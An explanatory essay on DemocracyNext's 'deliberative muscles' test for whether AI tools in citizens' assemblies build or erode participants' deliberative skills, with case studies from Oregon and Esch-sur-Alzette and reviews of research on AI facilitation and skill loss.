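# Claudia Chwalisz on using AI tools inside citizens' assemblies

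## Citizens' assemblies and Chwalisz's test for AI tools

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to be broadly representative, who learn about an issue, deliberate on it and make recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums held worldwide. Most of the interest in using AI in assemblies arises because they are slow and expensive. Claudia Chwalisz founded and runs DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies. She accepts AI for some of an assembly's work and opposes it for the rest, and she and her co-authors have proposed a test for telling the two apart.

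Organisers usually adjust sortition, the technical name for the lottery, so that members match the population on traits such as age and sex. They also tend to pay members and provide childcare, as Chwalisz explained in a July 2025 podcast interview, Denizen's *#61 Deliberative Democracy and AI*. To build the group, members have coffee or dinner together and talk about their values before they discuss anything controversial. They then study the issue and question experts. They alternate between sessions of the whole assembly and small groups, each with a facilitator who guides the discussion and draws out quieter members. They turn their ideas into draft recommendations, which usually need support from around 75 to 80% of members.

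Chwalisz came to this work about 15 years ago through research on populism, and she led the OECD's work on citizen participation from 2018 to 2022. Her work on AI took shape in 2023. That December, the MIT Center for Constructive Communication announced a two-year joint lab with DemocracyNext, which she led with MIT's Dimitra Dimitrakopoulou (*CCC and DemocracyNext Announce Tech-Enhanced Pop-Up Lab to Advance Citizens’ Assemblies*, 2023). The lab began with a student assembly in January 2024, and DemocracyNext scheduled field pilots to follow, including one in Deschutes County, Oregon. *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (McKinney and Chwalisz, 2025), a paper on how deliberation could grow, appeared in June 2025. In September 2025, DemocracyNext and the AI & Democracy Foundation launched the *DelibTech Network* (short for "deliberative technology"), an invitation-only group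 of technologists and practitioners.

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* followed on 9 July 2026. Chwalisz wrote it with Sammy McKinney and Eugene Yi, both doctoral students and DemocracyNext fellows, and Jorim Theuns, co-founder of Dembrane, which makes software that assemblies use to record and summarise discussions. The test is therefore a joint position, and it applies to tools like the one Theuns's company makes.

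### The argument for the test

The first premise, for Chwalisz and her colleagues, is that assemblies are valuable for more than their recommendations. Members also practise listening, giving reasons and reaching a shared decision, and the abilities they gain are a benefit in themselves. Chwalisz and her colleagues suspect that recommendations are also sounder when members have done this work themselves, though they call that a hypothesis. In the Denizen interview, Chwalisz gave a more political reason. She wants to spread deliberation because she wants people to have a sense of agency, and she thinks they can't build trust without spending long hours together.

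The second premise is that these abilities fade without use, which is why the authors call them muscles. They conclude from the two premises that a designer should ask of any tool whether it leaves people more or less capable of deliberating well. They present this as a central criterion, so cost and speed still matter.

The strength of the first premise depends on whether a few weekends of deliberation have a lasting effect on people. An assembly of fifty people also trains only those fifty. Chwalisz and colleagues reply that the benefit to society builds up across many assemblies and many years, and they want researchers to measure it by following members over time. Until someone does, nobody will know how large a benefit a badly chosen tool would destroy.

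The authors list seven deliberative muscles. They say that the list is incomplete and that the seven overlap:

- Self-reflection: examining one's own values and beliefs, with openness to changing one's mind.
- Reasoning: engaging critically with evidence and expertise.
- Dialogue: listening attentively, responding, and giving reasons for one's claims.
- Vulnerability: sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences.
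- Collaboration: moving from individual reasoning to a judgement that the group owns.
- Imagination: picturing futures and alternatives concretely enough to deliberate about them.
- Facilitation: guiding a small group productively and inclusively.

To sort tools, they borrow a distinction between complementary and competitive ones from *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), an essay in the magazine Nautilus by David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute. His example of a complementary tool is the abacus. People who train on one long enough stop needing the beads because they have a working model of the abacus in their heads. Krakauer classes the mechanical calculator as competitive, along with satellite navigation. A calculator gives the right answer just as reliably as an abacus, but its user learns nothing about how to get there.

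Krakauer is not very precise about his definitions, according to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and this matters here. He wrote that people who lose a competitive tool are "no better than when we started". Chwalisz and colleagues set a stronger condition, that the person's ability degrades. Many assembly members have hardly deliberated before, so they have little ability to lose over two weekends. They are more likely to miss a chance to practise, which is closer to Krakauer's version. Detecting this harm requires comparing members who had the tool with similar members who didn't, because asking people whether they feel worse off than when they arrived would miss it.

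The authors distinguish three kinds of automation by how much each reduces members' practice as citizens. Automating transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling takes away almost nothing, since taking minutes doesn't make anyone a better citizen. Using software to draft a summary or shorten a list of questions takes away work that members could have learned from, but may be worthwhile because they can still critique the result. The third kind is self-defeating because it removes the activity that made the event a deliberation. It includes automating sensemaking (sorting what a group has said into themes and working out where it stands), facilitation, or the emotional work of meeting another person.

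### Three tools in one weekend

Suppose fifty people meet for a weekend to decide what their town should do about its buses. A transport planner and a driver speak, with live captions on a screen. The captions let a member who is hard of hearing follow the driver's account. She still has to weigh it and decide what to say in reply, so the captions do almost none of her deliberating for her. They could still be wrong, and a garbled caption might mislead her badly. The muscle test doesn't cover accuracy, which needs a separate check.

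If members of an assembly write 120 questions and the experts have time for 15, a program could shorten the list. Chwalisz and colleagues take this idea from computer scientists who study large online deliberations, and they count it among the tools with a real drawback. Arguing over which questions matter most is itself an exercise in reasoning, and a filter could take some of that away from members. Chwalisz and colleagues are not consistent about who sets the priorities. In their overview table, the software filters and prioritises the questions, but their discussion of reasoning leaves the prioritising to citizens. Both can hold if members can see the whole list and restore any question the program dropped. Fifty people in a room could probably sort 120 questions by hand over lunch, so I would expect few organisers to need the filter at that size. It seems much more worthwhile with a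 thousand people online.

Members of a citizens' assembly produce many ideas, which someone has to group into themes. A language model can do this in a minute. If the organisers present its themes as what the assembly said, they have automated sensemaking, and the tool is self-defeating. One facilitator told a DelibTech Network meeting in May 2026 that clustering ideas "is the heart of the process", and others said the room lost energy once AI took it over. These are practitioners' impressions, which nobody has yet tested against a comparison group. If the organisers instead give members the themes as a rough draft and an hour to split, merge and rename them, the tool belongs with those that have drawbacks but are sometimes worth using. The assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used reviewed summaries in roughly this way.

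So the procedure around a tool can determine its class as much as the software does. The example also shows a change of emphasis in Chwalisz's work. The 2023 plan from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication listed AI-powered sensemaking among its aims, to help assemblies analyse and synthesise contributions more quickly. Three years later, she and her co-authors still want software to support that work, but they treat the speed as a temptation.

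### Evidence that people lose ability

Only the second premise, that abilities fade when a machine does the work, has experimental support. The better of the two main studies the authors cite, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), included three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total.

In the first experiment, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, after which the researchers removed it without warning. They had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

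Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers screened participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak solver could pass with an AI's help. The second experiment, with 667 people, used an unaided test at the start instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The third experiment, with 201 people, tested reading comprehension. The gap there was 76% against 89%, and the AI group skipped more.

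A side finding of the second experiment is the most useful result for Chwalisz's purposes. Of the people with AI, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the tool. These look very much like competitive and complementary uses of the same program. But participants chose how to use it, and Liu and colleagues warn that the difference in scores may not be causal.

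The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Chwalisz and colleagues go further when they cite the study as evidence that handing work to AI "atrophies our reasoning skills". *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an earlier trial that does point the same way, in which Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of roughly 1,000 high-school students while they practised mathematics. Those students' practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without GPT-4 they scored 17% below the control group. Liu and colleagues add that a version of the tutor with built-in scaffolding partly prevented this harm.

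The other study is better known but much weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people from Boston-area universities write short essays in three sessions while wearing caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 a search engine and 18 no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, none of them could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, while 16 of the 18 writers without tools could.

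That result weakened once people expected the question. In the second session, four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, compared with two unaided writers, and in the third it was six compared with two. The claim about lasting effects rests on a fourth session, in which 18 participants switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users who now wrote alone showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands than people who had written alone from the start. But they were also writing again on a topic they had already covered, which the neuroscientist Adam Green suggested as another possible explanation in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. Kosmyna told the magazine that the effects of habitual use cannot be determined from the study.

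Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants, and they find contradictions in the reported results. They also point out that the search-engine group did as well at quoting as the unaided writers, which counts against the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up a mental debt. I would put little weight on the brain recordings.

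In both studies and the trial with school students, each person worked alone on a task with a fixed endpoint. Deliberation requires other things, such as hearing out a stranger or accepting a compromise, and other members can prompt someone who has stopped trying. That might protect members from the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues measured, but the loss might also spread if other tables copy one table's habit of asking the machine. The laboratory tasks most closely match the reasoning muscle, and the experiments offer hardly any guidance on vulnerability or collaboration.

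### What the authors concede

Chwalisz and colleagues admit most of this. They describe the evidence on AI and cognition as plausible but not yet fully established, and they note that it mostly concerns individuals. Krakauer's distinction can be tested by taking a tool away and seeing what people can do without it. Hardly anyone has done that with the tools in their paper, so they classify each one by reasoning about whether it is likely to be complementary or competitive. Their classifications are best read as predictions, especially for Dembrane's products, which appear several times among the complementary examples.

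They also concede that gaining one skill can mean losing another. A calculator may weaken mental arithmetic but still help people do harder mathematics. Perhaps a group that no longer sorts its own ideas into themes would spend the hours it saves on its remaining disagreements. They leave that possibility to future research, but it is a serious one because assembly time is scarce.

The hardest case they raise is a tool that produces a measurably better recommendation, which members understand but could not have produced themselves. They give no general answer on when to accept it. Assemblies already accept a mild form of this trade-off, since members rely on experts for facts they could not have established alone. But members still judge what to do with those facts. A tool that supplied the recommendation would take over that judgement, and understanding a recommendation is much less demanding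 than reaching one. Still, for a town with a dangerous flood defence to fix, the better recommendation might matter more than members' practice in making such judgements. The people commissioning an assembly can use the muscle test to see what they would be giving up, but they still have to decide whether the better recommendation justifies the loss.

At the online launch on 9 July 2026, the respondents were mostly interested in using the framework. According to the organisers' own summary, DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), Lisa Gutermuth of the Mozilla Foundation thought it would help funders decide which applications to back. Maggie Hughes, who runs the software company Convoca, said that small design choices can decide whether a muscle grows or wastes away, and that naming the muscles helps builders make sense of what they learn. Mauricio Mejía, an adviser on democratic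 reform, welcomed the view of participation as an investment in democratic culture. He warned against pursuing synthetic substitutes for the friction-filled process of human decision-making and called for more democratic ownership of AI. The moderator, Andrew Sorota of the Office of Eric Schmidt, described the paper as the third in a series and said it covered why to scale deliberation, after earlier papers on the what and the how.

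The summary records no objections from any of them. Gutermuth, Mejía and Sorota had all commented on drafts of the paper, and Hughes and Sorota belong to the DelibTech Network that Chwalisz helps to coordinate, so the paper had a sympathetic hearing at its launch.

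## Preparation, transcription, translation and summaries

Chwalisz favours several uses of AI before an assembly meets, which members would hardly notice. She told Denizen that an assembly usually takes four to six months to set up, and she thinks that stage gets too little attention. Part of the work is winning over elected officials and public servants, which she does not expect AI ever to do well. Much of the rest is repetitive, and she noted that automating it does not always require a language model.

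DemocracyNext publishes a step-by-step guide to organising an assembly, with downloadable templates. In 2025, Chwalisz described it as a static website and said her institute was interested in making it into an easier-to-use tool. DemocracyNext does not appear to have released such a tool by December 2026, although its *AI Policy* (2026) lets staff use AI to plan sessions and design workshops. Other organisations have started on similar tools. In Germany, Mehr Demokratie's *Organizing mini-publics with AI* describes an assistant that guides local officials from a first idea to a concrete plan. Its makers were due to present the assistant on 2 December 2026. In Finland, Sitra's *Digital assistant for consultation and preparation* describes a project, running until August 2027, to help government officials choose how to consult the public.

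A planning tool doesn't take practice away from assembly members, but it might take some away from officials, and Chwalisz and her co-authors also want the institutions around an assembly to become more capable. An official who follows a tool's prompts through a first assembly might learn enough to run the second one alone, or might need the tool every time. Organisers also decide the wording of the assembly's question during preparation, so a tool that suggests wording has far more influence than one that schedules meetings.

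Organisers then have to prepare the evidence. Chwalisz and colleagues observe that information packs are often long and text-heavy, so members with more time and education are more likely to read them. They suggest using AI to turn the packs into podcasts, videos or images, and they want human subject experts to stay involved while organisers decide what evidence to include and write the first drafts. But both of those steps come before the conversion. A program that turns a twelve-page briefing on flood risk into a six-minute podcast has to leave out most of the briefing, and an expert who approved the briefing has not approved the cuts. Someone with the same expertise would need to check the podcast too.

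Members may also learn less from an easier pack. In the Denizen interview, Chwalisz cited education research suggesting that people learn best when they have to present material to others, and remember more when they write by hand. A podcast is probably a clear gain for members who would never have opened the pack, but its benefit to those who would have read it is doubtful unless organisers also ask people to explain the material to each other.

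### The first recorded assemblies

Most of an assembly's detailed work happens in small groups, and outsiders rarely learn what people said there. In early trials with MIT, Chwalisz set out to record those conversations. DemocracyNext's *The First-Ever Tech-Enhanced Student Assembly* describes three days in January 2024 when a dozen MIT students deliberated on rules for generative AI in the classroom. They had signed up for it as a workshop, so they were not chosen by lottery. Graduate students supplied AI-generated summaries of the recorded conversations and displays mapping tension and closeness between speakers. The organisers surveyed members before and after, but the account gives no results. It also raises the question of where members need to lead the synthesis themselves, which became a central question of the 2026 paper.

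The trial in Deschutes County, Oregon, that autumn was a real citizens' assembly, on youth homelessness. According to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent, inclusive democratic process* (2024), the organisers sent 12,750 letters and chose 30 delegates by lottery. The delegates met over two weekends and agreed to let researchers record their discussions in groups of four to six. At the second weekend, they received AI-generated summaries of their discussions from two weeks earlier and could also see what the other groups had discussed. In the past, delegates would have relied on facilitators' handwritten notes, which the centre calls imperfect.

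After a two-week gap, a summary works mainly as a memory aid. It could save a group from repeating itself, but it could also replace what delegates remember with what the software selected. Answering the four research questions that the centre announced would not show which happened. The questions concern how ideas evolve, how formats affect the recommendations, which facilitation strategies encourage openness, and what makes delegates feel heard. No findings from the Deschutes recordings seem to have appeared since. Suyash Fulay and two MIT colleagues published *The Empty Chair* (2025), but it covers a separate 19-member student assembly and a tool that simulates absent stakeholders, so it has little on transcripts or summaries.

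### Esch-sur-Alzette

The fullest trial DemocracyNext has been involved in ran from March to June 2026 in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second city. *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) records that the city invited 10,000 residents, 551 registered, and the organisers formed an assembly of 40. Its members met seven times to recommend how Esch should rethink its public spaces. Milan Anton and Liz Thielen work for Snakke & Co., the firm that ran the sessions, and Thielen was the lead facilitator.

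Two of Chwalisz's colleagues, James MacDonald-Nelson and Hannah Terry, described the procedure in DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026). Before each small-group discussion, the facilitator scanned a code to open Dembrane on a phone, then put the phone in the middle of the table. The software transcribed the conversation in the table's language without identifying the speakers. Anyone could pause it to say something off the record. Thielen and Evelien Nieuwenburg, a co-founder of Dembrane, monitored all the groups from a laptop.

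When a discussion ended, Dembrane generated an analysis of the transcript. Members and their facilitator checked it together, using a "verify" function to correct anything the software had got wrong. Dembrane could then translate the analysis, which the groups used to report back to the whole assembly. The translations also let a facilitator who spoke no French read in English what the French-speaking tables had discussed.

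The organisers had planned to mix languages at each table and have facilitators and members interpret for one another. Constant interpretation slowed the conversation, and some members were hesitant to speak. After the first session, the facilitators regrouped people by language. Software then passed results between tables, and people at each table mostly spoke a shared language. Chwalisz and her co-authors class real-time translation as complementary because it lets members hear each other's reasons in their own language. There is little evidence for this in Esch, because the regrouping largely removed the need for real-time translation at the tables. Members did use translation apps when they struggled for words, though the apps were sometimes slow.

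Regrouping also reduced direct conversation between language communities. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry reply that the tables were diverse in other ways. The Luxembourgish-speaking table, for example, included some of the youngest and oldest members, and multilingual members moved between groups.

The assembly kept human interpreters throughout. A local association that supports immigrant workers provided them for presentations to the whole assembly, and one member's husband interpreted for her into Turkish. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry write that a person in the room catches things no tool will. DemocracyNext's *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* (2026), which gives takeaways from a webinar that Chwalisz moderated, includes interpreters' ability to convey emotion. In the webinar invitation, which has the same title, a Spanish interpreter at a European Union citizens' panel says that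 the slowness of interpretation stops people interrupting, so they have to hear each other out. That may suit a formal session better than a table of six people finishing each other's half-formed ideas.

### Where the accounts of Esch differ

Chwalisz and colleagues write that the Esch assembly deliberated in seven languages, but six is the better-supported number. The webinar invitation lists Luxembourgish, French and English as the main languages, with Turkish, Arabic and Portuguese added. Some of these six were used mainly through interpreters. For the figure of seven, Chwalisz and colleagues cite MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, who give no such total but do list seven native languages among the facilitators, including Dutch and Italian. That may be where the figure came from. Anton and Thielen describe the multilingual design without giving a number. The city had sent its invitation letters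 in five languages, including German.

The accounts also differ on who checked the summaries. The 2026 paper mentions facilitators, while MacDonald-Nelson and Terry describe members and facilitators checking together. Anton and Thielen say the facilitation team reviewed and validated all AI-assisted outputs. These accounts can all be true if members checked their own table's analysis and facilitators checked everything. But a French-speaking table that approved its analysis in French may not be able to judge the Luxembourgish translation, so checking the translation depends on a facilitator who reads both languages.

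Anton and Thielen also report more use of AI than the other accounts. Besides Dembrane, their team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process and structure documents and help with drafting, and DeepL for additional translation. They stress that the recommendations still came mainly from worksheets, cards and the members' own presentations, and that the team used software as an additional way to check patterns and compare outputs.

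The largest sensemaking task took place between sessions. Members had produced 91 "guiding ideas" over three sessions, such as greening the streets or taking space back from cars. Before the fifth session, someone consolidated these into four themes and then into 30 drafting ideas, from which members wrote their recommendations. Anton and Thielen do not say who did this or with which tools, though synthesis was part of their firm's job. They list fair synthesis across languages among the challenges they faced.

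Members had done some grouping earlier, and they later reviewed and amended the drafts. But reducing 91 ideas to 30 involves many decisions about which ideas are the same, and those decisions are the work Chwalisz and her co-authors most want members to do. The problem would remain if the facilitators had done it all by hand. Chwalisz and her co-authors accept this about facilitation, warning that a human who does all the work can also leave a group no more capable than before.

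### Finished summaries and drafts

The paper argues against automatic sensemaking, citing facilitators' reports of lost energy and a warning from Zakia Elvang of We Do Democracy, a Danish organisation, about a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and the encounter. A summary made from members' own words seems transparent, but members did not make it themselves and feel less attached to it.

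A summary could have hidden a disagreement about safety in Esch. Some members found visible police reassuring, while others preferred better lighting and more activity in the streets. A program could accurately summarise this as "members want safer public spaces". Everyone would agree with that sentence, and the disagreement would be lost before anyone had worked through it. If a facilitator presents the sentence as a draft and asks what is wrong with it, a member who dislikes surveillance has a reason to object, and the members at the table have to write something more exact. The assembly did eventually reach a more exact position, asking the city to evaluate where cameras are justified and where better design or a social presence would suit a place better.

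Chwalisz and colleagues accept first-pass summaries that members can question and revise. But people who revise a text tend to stay close to it, and a fluent summary is easy to approve at the end of a long day. Facilitators could ask each table to write down its own main points before seeing the summary. Members could then compare the two and would be more likely to notice omissions, which are harder to spot than mistakes.

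It is unclear from the facilitators' reports whether a draft prevents the loss of energy or only reduces it. Facilitators also have a professional interest in the work that software might take over. Their observations are still evidence, but this interest is a reason to ask members as well.

### Dembrane's argument maps

Dembrane is also trying out a way to show a group its thinking without a written summary. The paper describes a research preview that draws a network of arguments for people to explore. A language model first turns each argument into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that arguments with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then measures the distance between every pair. A common measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the angle widens.

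With *n* arguments there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which soon become too many to draw. Dembrane therefore keeps only a minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all the arguments with the shortest total length.

Suppose four people discuss a town square:

- A: Close the square to cars so that children can play.
- B: Plant trees in the square to keep it cool.
- C: Replace the square's parking spaces with trees.
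- D: Keep the parking spaces, because some people cannot walk far.

To build the tree, the software can take the links in order from the shortest and skip any that joins two arguments already connected. With invented distances, the result is:

| Pair | Distance | In the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.20 | Yes |
| A–C | 0.30 | Yes |
| A–B | 0.35 | No, both already connect through C |
| C–D | 0.40 | Yes, and all four are now joined |
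| A–D | 0.45 | No |
| B–D | 0.80 | No |

The total length is 0.90. C is in the middle because it combines two topics, and the other three are at the edges. Chwalisz and her co-authors describe the same pattern in Dembrane's maps, where arguments that combine topics are central and more unusual arguments are at the edges.

The map leaves out half of the distances. A and B are closer to each other than C and D are, yet only C and D have a line between them. For the 91 ideas in Esch, a tree would show 90 links out of 4,095. A small change in wording can also change the links. If someone reworded D so that its distance from A fell to 0.38, D would be linked to A instead.

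More seriously, the map does not show agreement, because distance measures similarity of meaning. C and D contradict each other but are close together because both are about parking. The map also does not show how many people hold a view or how strong their reasons are, so D could be the most important objection in the room and still look marginal. In a multilingual assembly, an argument might even appear at the edge because the model handles its language badly.

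A facilitator could use these gaps by asking members why D is placed under C, since they would have to explain the conflict themselves. The map would be misleading as a report of what the assembly thinks. The paper includes no results from members who have used such a map.

### Who has evaluated the tools

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in it. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry work for DemocracyNext, which advised on the assembly's design, and they wrote their essay before the assembly finished. They report that Dembrane reduced facilitators' workload and let members see their contributions in their own words, but they give no error rates. A Dembrane co-founder was there to keep the system working, and most assemblies would not have that help.

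The 2026 paper has a similar weakness, because its co-author Jorim Theuns is Dembrane's chief executive, as the paper discloses. Its section on collaboration gives Dembrane's summaries in Esch and Dembrane's argument maps as examples of good uses of AI, and none of the harmful uses it names is a Dembrane product. Its reasoning can still be sound, but its examples are not independent evidence that the software works.

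Measuring accuracy would not be hard. Someone could transcribe a sample of the recordings by hand and count the words that the software changed, dropped or added, as a share of the total. Each language would need a separate count, because good results in French could hide poor ones in Luxembourgish. If Dembrane kept the corrections that members made with the "verify" function, these would also show how often members rejected the software's account of their table's discussion.

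Outside researchers have begun to study such tools. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, presents a pilot study from the University of Turku in Finland on writing assembly statements with AI. DemocracyNext's *From Projects to Permanence* draws lessons from Esch and central Oregon, but it is another insider's account. The University of Luxembourg was responsible for an independent evaluation of the Esch assembly.

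That evaluation could also include people whom the organisers' accounts miss. Anton and Thielen mark six members as having withdrawn, and most individual measures received between 23 and 28 votes in total. If members who struggled with the languages or disliked the recording were more likely to leave or stay away, the satisfaction of those who remained would make the tools look better than they were.

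## AI in place of facilitators and participants

Chwalisz told Denizen that many local assemblies have 30 to 50 members and some national ones have 150 to 200. Everyone else affected by the decision is left out. To get around this limit, researchers have proposed using software either to run the discussions, so that far more people could join, or to stand in for participants.

McKinney and Chwalisz think the debate is vague because people talk about deliberation "at scale" without saying what should grow. Their 2025 paper separates five dimensions:

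| Dimension | What grows | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling out | The number of people in one process | Moderating many groups at once, synthesising public input |
| Scaling up | The level of government, up to the global | Translation |
| Scaling across | The number of assemblies and of institutions holding them | Planning and preparing documents |
| Scaling deep | Influence on decisions, for example through permanent assemblies | Communicating with the public, making recommendations easier to implement |
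| Scaling in | The quality of the deliberation | Assisting facilitators, pointing out absent perspectives |

AI facilitation mainly helps with scaling out. It does little to help when a city holds good assemblies but ignores their recommendations, which is a failure of scaling deep.

### The case for more people

In the Denizen interview, Chwalisz set out the arguments for scaling out. More participants might make a decision more legitimate, and a larger, more varied crowd might have better ideas. More people would also gain the trust and sense of agency that come from taking part. Advocates also point to the cost of paying and training human moderators.

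Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, goes further, arguing that AI can support structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people, that the tools already exist, and that the obstacles are political and bureaucratic. But Weinberg's examples are mostly about synthesis. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a land-use dispute. This helps officials take in more opinions, but residents can respond without listening to anyone else.

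Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, offer better evidence because their participants talked to each other. The participants used Stanford's online platform, which runs video discussions in groups of about ten. Speakers join a queue and get 45 seconds a turn. The software prompts people who have stayed silent, intervenes over uncivil language and takes the group through an agenda of proposals. It also polls members on whether they have discussed each proposal enough. Fishkin and colleagues call the platform "AI-assisted" because the group makes such decisions itself.

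In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy in 104 of these groups, while a control group of 661 answered essentially the same questionnaire without deliberating. The deliberators' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Compared with the control group, their views changed significantly on 22 of the 27 questions that divided the parties most sharply. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants.

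The researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, shortly before the midterm elections. Deliberators who considered climate important to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress than deliberators who didn't. The control group showed hardly any such link. Concern about crime, which the deliberators had not discussed, predicted people's preferences about equally well whether or not they had deliberated.

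These results are strong evidence for deliberation but weaker evidence for the moderator. The control group had no discussion, briefing materials or expert panels, so any of these could have caused the changes. To compare the moderator with human ones, Fishkin and colleagues rely on participants' ratings, which were at least as high as in human-moderated projects. The project was also a Deliberative Poll, which measures individual opinions before and after discussion, whereas members of a citizens' assembly have to write recommendations together.

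In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI facilitators directly. They randomly assigned 281 groups, with 1,475 people, to a human facilitator, GPT-4o, a single message urging people to share information, or no facilitation. Each group had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event, with the relevant facts spread among its members. GPT-4o increased the amount of information that groups shared by getting the least active members to contribute more. But neither the human nor the AI facilitators significantly affected the final choice. The groups were solving a puzzle with a best answer rather than settling a dispute over values, so the result may not carry over to assemblies.

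### Trust and cost

Chwalisz doubts that large processes can produce the same trust as small ones. She considers 30 to 50 people close to ideal because everyone can get to know one another, and she thinks they do much of this outside the formal sessions. In the Denizen interview, she describes an Irish assembly that seated an older truck driver, openly homophobic for most of his life, with a young gay man who worked in tech. They became close friends over five months, partly by going to the pub.

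We can't tell from one friendship how often this happens. Adding participants also need not make the discussion groups larger, since Stanford's had only about ten people. But a thousand participants couldn't all get to know each other, and if they met online, they couldn't go to the pub together either. Fishkin and colleagues' results suggest that people can move closer on policy without either, though more agreement about nuclear power doesn't necessarily mean that they trust each other.

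On cost, she replies that online processes stop looking cheap once organisers include everyone the lottery selects. In many cases, she said, between a fifth and a third of those people had no computer at home that they could use for every session. Organisers who pay members, lend equipment and teach people to use it may spend more than they would in person. She gave no cost figures, and whether online processes cost more depends on what one compares.

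Suppose members receive €100 a day, a facilitator costs €500 a day and each table seats ten. Excluding venues, travel and equipment, an assembly of a thousand would cost €100,000 a day for members and €50,000 for facilitators. Replacing the facilitators with free AI software would cut the total by a third, but the remaining €100,000 would still be more than 13 times the €7,500 a day needed for fifty members with human facilitators.

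### Poor facilitation and lost practice

Chwalisz and colleagues also make two objections to AI facilitators themselves. The first, and the only one that depends on the quality of the software, is that AI facilitates badly. Their main example is Stanford's platform, which they describe as giving everyone equal speaking time. Some people need longer to tell a personal story, and an introvert may listen for most of a session before saying anything. A facilitator in the DelibTech Network warned that rigid limits could make people anxious or silence them. Chwalisz and colleagues also ask how an AI would handle a member who bursts into tears, which they say happens fairly often.

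Fishkin and colleagues describe a limit on each turn, not on total speaking time, so a member can rejoin the queue. Forty-five seconds is still very short for describing a bereavement, but designers can change the limit. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that AI facilitators may become better at adapting, and *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) presents a self-learning AI facilitator for several kinds of group task. An objection based on what AI does badly today could be out of date within a year or two.

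Their deeper objection is that democratic societies need more people who can facilitate, and automating the work takes away chances to learn it. A better AI facilitator would make this worse because organisers would have less reason to train people.

Human professionals can cause the same problem if they do all the work themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues think the best facilitators gradually withdraw, and they want experts to spend more of their time training others. An assembly that hires consultants for two weekends may spread very little skill. Organisers could also phase out software, for instance by having it give members plenty of prompts on the first day and none by the last. By their test, that would be better than a professional who never steps back. Their objection therefore applies to software that a group comes to depend on, and organisers could check for that dependence by switching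 the software off for a session.

Chwalisz and colleagues also acknowledge that there are too few skilled facilitators to meet demand. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compares AI facilitation with no facilitation in five-minute discussions about dividing money among charities. It argues that hardly anyone hires a professional for such a short meeting, so even a slightly useful AI would be an improvement. That is reasonable for a workplace stand-up but less persuasive for a citizens' assembly, where organizers could train some local people as facilitators during the months of preparation.

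The aids that Chwalisz and colleagues accept leave a person in charge. Software can draft a discussion guide from earlier examples, and transcription can free the facilitator from taking notes. In online meetings, software can privately alert the facilitator to people who have not spoken or themes the group has missed. Stanford's platform also prompts quiet participants. Chwalisz and colleagues criticise the platform's timekeeping, but they suggest that features like these prompts could help citizens facilitate their own groups.

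In the podcast, interviewer Jenny Stefanotti guessed that Chwalisz would prefer AI as a "facilitation buddy" to AI as a replacement. Chwalisz called this a good extrapolation of some of her thinking and added that the 2025 paper did not say so explicitly.

### Agents that represent a person

Some proposals would replace the members as well. Hidalgo and colleagues have worked on AI agents that learn a person's stated preferences. Chwalisz and colleagues write that the agent then represents that person in a simulated deliberation, and they object that this removes every chance to practise deliberating, including working out what one thinks. In the Denizen interview, Chwalisz called it very dangerous to skip the conversation about values or let language models calculate people's preferences.

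The paper *Habermolt* (2026) gives the best reason to try delegating deliberation to AI representatives. An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Their attention therefore limits how many people take part and for how long. A parent with two jobs, for example, might have no say without an AI representative.

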